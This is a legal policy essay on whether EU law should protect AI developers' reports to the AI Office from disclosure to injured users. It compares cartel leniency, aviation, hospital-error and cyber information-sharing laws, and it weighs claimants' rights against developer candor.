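The EU could protect what a developer writes specifically for the AI Office and still let an injured user obtain the tests and emails behind it. Laws on cartels, aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already do something similar. This narrow protection would do claimants fairly little harm, but it might not make developers much more candid, because lawyers worry about emails as well as reports. If the protection also covered the emails, some people could no longer prove good claims.

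### Cartel confessions

The strictest model is the European Union's *Directive 2014/104/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Damages Directive for cartel victims. It sorts the documents in a competition authority's file by when a court can order someone to disclose them:

| Documents | When a court can order disclosure |
|---|---|
| Leniency statements, and settlement submissions in which a company admits its part to speed up the case | Never |
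| Information that someone prepared specially for the authority's proceedings, and what the authority sent to the parties | Once the authority closes its proceedings |
| Everything else, such as emails from the time of the cartel | At any time |

The ban also covers the company's own copy of its confession. Under Article 7, a person who obtained a confession only through access to the authority's file can't use it to claim damages either. A company can't protect an ordinary document by calling it a leniency statement, because the claimant can ask the judge to check it privately. The directive doesn't change the EU's rules on access requests.

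A leniency statement must be voluntary, must describe the company's own role in the cartel, and must be written specifically to win immunity or a smaller fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union read a related directive just as narrowly in its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025). Two Austrian construction companies had confessed to the competition authority and wanted to keep their confessions and the attached documents out of a criminal file that other people could read. The court ruled that the confessions were protected from victims seeking compensation, but the documents supplied to explain or prove them were not.

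According to the 2014 directive's recitals, companies might stop confessing if a confession left them worse off in court than cartel members who stayed silent. Confessions also help victims, since most claims follow an authority's decision.

This argument is weaker for AI. The injured user already knows about the injury and can sue without a confession from the developer. The recitals also limit the protection to "voluntary and self-incriminating" statements, while signatories provide much of a Model Report to meet a legal duty. The only passage in the sample report that resembles a confession is the engineers' frank view of the cause, and even that isn't voluntary if the Code of Practice requires it.

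### Aviation reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that endanger aircraft. Authorities and airlines must keep the details confidential and can't use them to attribute blame or liability. Employers generally can't punish staff for what they report. These protections for staff don't cover wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk".

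The regulation mainly protects the people who report, so its most useful lesson for AI may be that a developer could leave its engineers' names out of the Model Report. The engineers might then be more willing to speak frankly. Omitting the names would do little harm to an injured user's product liability claim, but the user might need them to prove negligence.

The European Commission found in a review that the regulation had increased the number and quality of reports, but that its protections for staff were difficult to apply. The regulation also made many reports compulsory, so the increase isn't clear evidence that confidentiality encourages candor.

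Confidentiality protections can keep safety information from the public, as they did after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Two Dutch media companies asked their government for related safety information, and it refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024) that the confidentiality was justified and proportionate. According to a dpa report in the Selangor Journal, the court accepted that confidentiality restricted freedom of information but considered it central to sharing safety data.

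### Hospital errors

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analysis of medical errors to independent patient safety organizations. A patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis or use it as evidence. The patient can still get original records, such as medical charts and bills, even if the hospital sent copies to the organization.

Hospitals can't use the Act to withhold reports that they must make anyway. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a hospital refused to give a patient's family its reports on harmful incidents because it had placed them in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court ordered the hospital to produce the reports because state law required it to create them.

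By the same logic, a serious incident report to the AI Office would get no protection, and a Model Report might not either. But an AI version of the Act could protect engineers' internal discussions if the developer held them as part of a safety review and shared the results with an independent body.

Protecting these discussions would encourage more candor than protecting a finished report, because lawyers often stop companies from writing an analysis at all. It would also deprive claimants of more evidence, since the engineers' explanation of why the assistant goes along with a user's despair might appear only in those discussions.

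### Cyberattacks

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and each other about threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that Congress wanted both sides to understand threats better by combining what they knew. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the protections for companies that share:

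- an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act
- limits on liability related to sharing
- safeguards against losing legal privilege

The second protection stops customers from suing a company for sharing information as the law allows, but they can still sue it for the poor security that let the attackers in. If a developer told the AI Office about the three failed conversations, a similar rule for AI would protect it from a claim for breach of confidence, but not from the injured user's claim.

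The rule on privilege might suit AI best, because federal appeals courts have mostly held that a company that shares a privileged document with a regulator can no longer withhold it from other parties. Congress has made an exception for banks that share documents with their supervisors. If it did the same for AI developers, the AI Office might see more of their lawyers' analysis. Claimants would lose little, since they have no right to a privileged memo while it stays in the developer's files.

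A stopgap keeps the cyber law's protections in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The law lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days in early 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). In October, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul wouldn't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech.

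Information companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the short renewals make long-term planning difficult. A temporary law would create the same problem for an AI developer, which would need to know when writing a report that the protection then in force would still apply if a claimant requested the report years later.

### Separating the facts from the report

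The four laws differ in what they protect, but all of them protect a communication or analysis more than the events it describes. A cartel member's old emails remain available after it confesses, as does a patient's medical record after the hospital analyzes the error. Under a similar rule for AI, a claimant could ask the developer's engineers why the assistant failed, but not what they told the AI Office about it.

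Suppose the EU protected only what a developer writes specially for the AI Office:

| Passage | What the user would lose | What the user could still request |
|---|---|---|
| Test figures | The summary in the report | The original results and the 1,000 conversations |
| Security of the weights | Nothing useful for the claim | Nothing useful for the claim |
| Frank view of the cause | The explanation written for the AI Office | Earlier emails and notes, and the engineers' testimony where national law allows it |
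| Planned fix | The description in the report | Internal plans and records of the retraining |

The test figures are the easiest case. They exist whether or not the developer reports them, so copying them into a protected document shouldn't make the originals secret.

The effect of protecting the engineers' frank view of the cause is harder to judge. If they had already explained the problem in an email, the user could get the email and would lose little. If they first wrote it down for the AI Office, the user could lose the only written explanation. The protection would also give a developer that feared lawsuits a reason to tell its engineers to write nothing about the cause until they started on the report.

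The protection would also weaken the penalty for withholding evidence, because a developer that lawfully withheld its frank view wouldn't trigger the presumption of a defect.

The root cause analysis that follows an injury should probably stay available. The AI Act already requires the developer to report the incident, and the analysis may be the best evidence of why that particular user was harmed. Legislators could copy the cartel rule and delay disclosure until any AI Office case has closed. They would need to word the provision carefully, because the cartel rule covers only information prepared for an authority's proceedings, and developers must report serious incidents even when there are no proceedings.

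### What did the courts require before the 2014 directive?

Pfleiderer, a German maker of wood products, had bought decorative paper from members of a cartel. It asked the German competition authority for its file on the cartel, including the leniency documents, so it could prepare a claim. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law didn't forbid access, but that national judges had to weigh the victim's interest in compensation against the value of the leniency programme.

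This gave companies little certainty. A court in Bonn weighed the interests and refused Pfleiderer access to the leniency documents. In 2012 an English judge took a similar approach in a case about the switchgear cartel, but ordered disclosure of a few passages after reading the disputed documents. A developer writing to the AI Office under such a rule wouldn't know whether a judge would later order disclosure of what it wrote.

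*Donau Chemie* (2013) concerned an Austrian law that let outsiders see a cartel court's file only if every party to the case agreed. An association of printing companies wanted the file on a cartel in printing chemicals, and the parties refused. The Court of Justice rejected the law because it gave judges no chance to weigh the interests for and against disclosure. Cartel members could block access even for victims who had no other way to get the evidence. The Court of Justice also warned against granting access automatically.

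Both judgments applied when EU law had no specific rule on the subject. The 2014 directive replaced this weighing with a complete ban on disclosing confessions. Migani considers the ban inconsistent with the directive's aim of full compensation. Baratta's *Disclosure of Leniency Corporate Statements and Settlement Submissions* contrasts the same aim with the "blacklisted" documents. Peyer (2014) argues that EU legislators and courts, to protect public enforcement, have reduced victims' incentive to sue.

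EU legislators could therefore write a fixed rule for AI reports too, although a single EU country probably couldn't do so for product liability cases.

### What might Article 47 of the Charter require?

A new EU rule would also have to respect Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. The Charter allows limits on that right, but they must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and leave the essence of the right intact.

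In the Austrian construction case, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated people under criminal investigation differently from victims. It held that an authority can't refuse to show them a confession just because of the type of document it is. Someone has to examine whether secrecy is justified in the particular case. The court relied partly on a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, which had found a trial seriously flawed because judges withheld evidence based on its type without analyzing its content.

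Victims seeking compensation got no such examination, so Article 47 probably doesn't give every claimant a right to every useful document. But those victims could still seek the attached documents and other existing evidence. The court didn't decide whether a ban would be lawful if the confession were the only proof.

A rule that protected only the developer's communication with the AI Office would have a good chance of surviving a challenge, especially if a judge could check that the document qualified for protection. Extending the rule to test results and emails would make it much more vulnerable, because the injured user might have a right to compensation but no way to prove the claim.

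Legislators could reduce the risk by giving claimants something in return. For example, if a developer relied on the protection and the user had no other way to explain the failure, the court could presume that the assistant was defective. The developer could try to rebut the presumption or disclose the passage voluntarily. But the presumption would also reduce the developer's incentive to be candid, because using the protection could hurt its case in court.

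### Could developers hide facts in protected reports?

A developer could label every discussion of self-harm "for the AI Office" and refuse to give any of it to the user. Existing laws offer reasonable safeguards against this. Under the cartel rules, a judge can check the label, evidence that exists independently of the proceedings stays available, and the protected parts of a document must be separated from the rest. American hospitals can't protect original records by sending them to a patient safety organization.

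These safeguards work only if the developer keeps ordinary records. A developer might send its test results to the AI Office and delete its own copies, or let its engineers discuss failures only in protected meetings. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to keep test results, failure logs and records of changes outside the protected channel. It could also remove the protection from a developer that knowingly hid a hazard from users, much as aviation law makes an exception for wilful misconduct.

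Even then, the protection might change less than developers hope. Engineers who know that claimants can get their emails will still hesitate to speculate in them, even if the finished Model Report is secret. And American courts wouldn't have to follow an EU ban. The ban would make an objection by the AI Office more persuasive, since a German claimant couldn't get the report either. But the developer would still have to produce its emails in ordinary discovery.

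### Who would check the AI Office?

Secrecy would also make it harder to find out whether the AI Office had ignored a warning, so a ban on releasing the sample report could protect officials as much as the developer. If the report reached the office in March and the assistant injured someone in October, journalists would want to know what officials did in between.

Other checks are possible even if the reports stay secret. The European Ombudsman can inspect confidential documents when investigating a complaint, but it can't order the AI Office to act. The office could also publish anonymized annual figures, as European countries do for aviation, though an annual total wouldn't show that the office had overlooked a particular report.

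A better compromise might be to protect the developer's analysis but publish a dated list of the reports received and the action taken on each. Journalists could then see, for example, whether the AI Office had received a report in March and done nothing by October. A developer might still object that the list would attract claimants, but in cartel cases the EU courts have given little weight to a company's interest in avoiding claims.

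### Are there less drastic options?

Most of the milder options need no new legislation, but each protects against only some readers:

| Option | Is new legislation needed? | Main benefit for the developer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality circle | Not in product liability cases | Rivals and newspapers don't see the document | The user can't warn other people |
| Delayed release | Yes, for a fixed delay in court | Claimants can't interfere with an investigation | Compensation may take longer |
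| Non-confidential summary | No | Technical details stay secret | The summary may leave out too much |
| Recorded oral briefing | No | It has no written statement to disclose | Claimants may lose the explanation |
| Express rule on access requests | Yes, an amendment to EU law | It knows in advance what the public can see | The public may lose access |

**Confidentiality circles** let a few named people read a document but forbid them to share it. Courts in product liability cases can already set these up to protect trade secrets. In the European Commission's AI Act investigations, outside lawyers or experts given access who take a job with the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation must also report this and confirm that they no longer have the documents. A circle protects the developer's training methods from rivals, but it doesn't reduce the developer's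 fear of paying damages, because the claimant can still use the document in court.

**Delayed release** makes the most sense while the AI Office is investigating. A judge in a product liability case might postpone a disclosure order because of the investigation, but a general ban on disclosure until it closed would need EU legislation. Legislators would also have to pause the time limit for claims, as they did for cartel victims, because otherwise the user's time to sue could run out before the report became available. Access requests need no new rule, because the existing exceptions already allow a delay.

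**Non-confidential summaries** could give the public the most useful facts. A summary of the sample report might include the finding that the assistant encouraged self-harm in fewer than 1% of difficult test conversations, without describing the test or the training. The Commission can already demand redacted versions of documents in its file, and asking for one when the developer submits the report would take less work than arguing about each sentence after a journalist requests the report. The developer shouldn't have the final say over the summary, since it has a reason to make the results sound harmless.

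The AI Office could take **oral briefings** when engineers volunteer a frank view of the cause, and keep the record itself. In cartel cases, the Commission records a spoken confession and makes its own transcript, so officials have a full account and the company has no written statement for a claimant to demand. An unrecorded telephone call would be much worse, because officials might forget or misunderstand what they heard. Even with a recorded briefing, the transcript would be open to access requests, though the office could try to withhold it, and a signatory would still have to submit a written Model Report.

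An **express rule on access requests** would settle whether the AI Office can withhold Model Reports as a class. Existing EU rules vary in strength. Better Regulation's *Article 16a* (2024) reproduces a rule that places documents used to enforce EU sanctions under professional secrecy. The rule in Better Regulation's *Article 32 Confidentiality* (2024) protects information that people supply to authorities, but lets the Commission publish general information in summary form.

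A rule for AI could keep training methods and security details confidential but require the AI Office to release test results for any model that the public already uses. Developers would have more certainty than under the present law, and users would still get the results they need.

But an access rule, like the exemption for incident reports in California's SB 53, would protect only the regulator's copy. A court could still order the developer to produce its own copy, so a developer that stays silent because it fears lawsuits would have little reason to start talking to the regulator.
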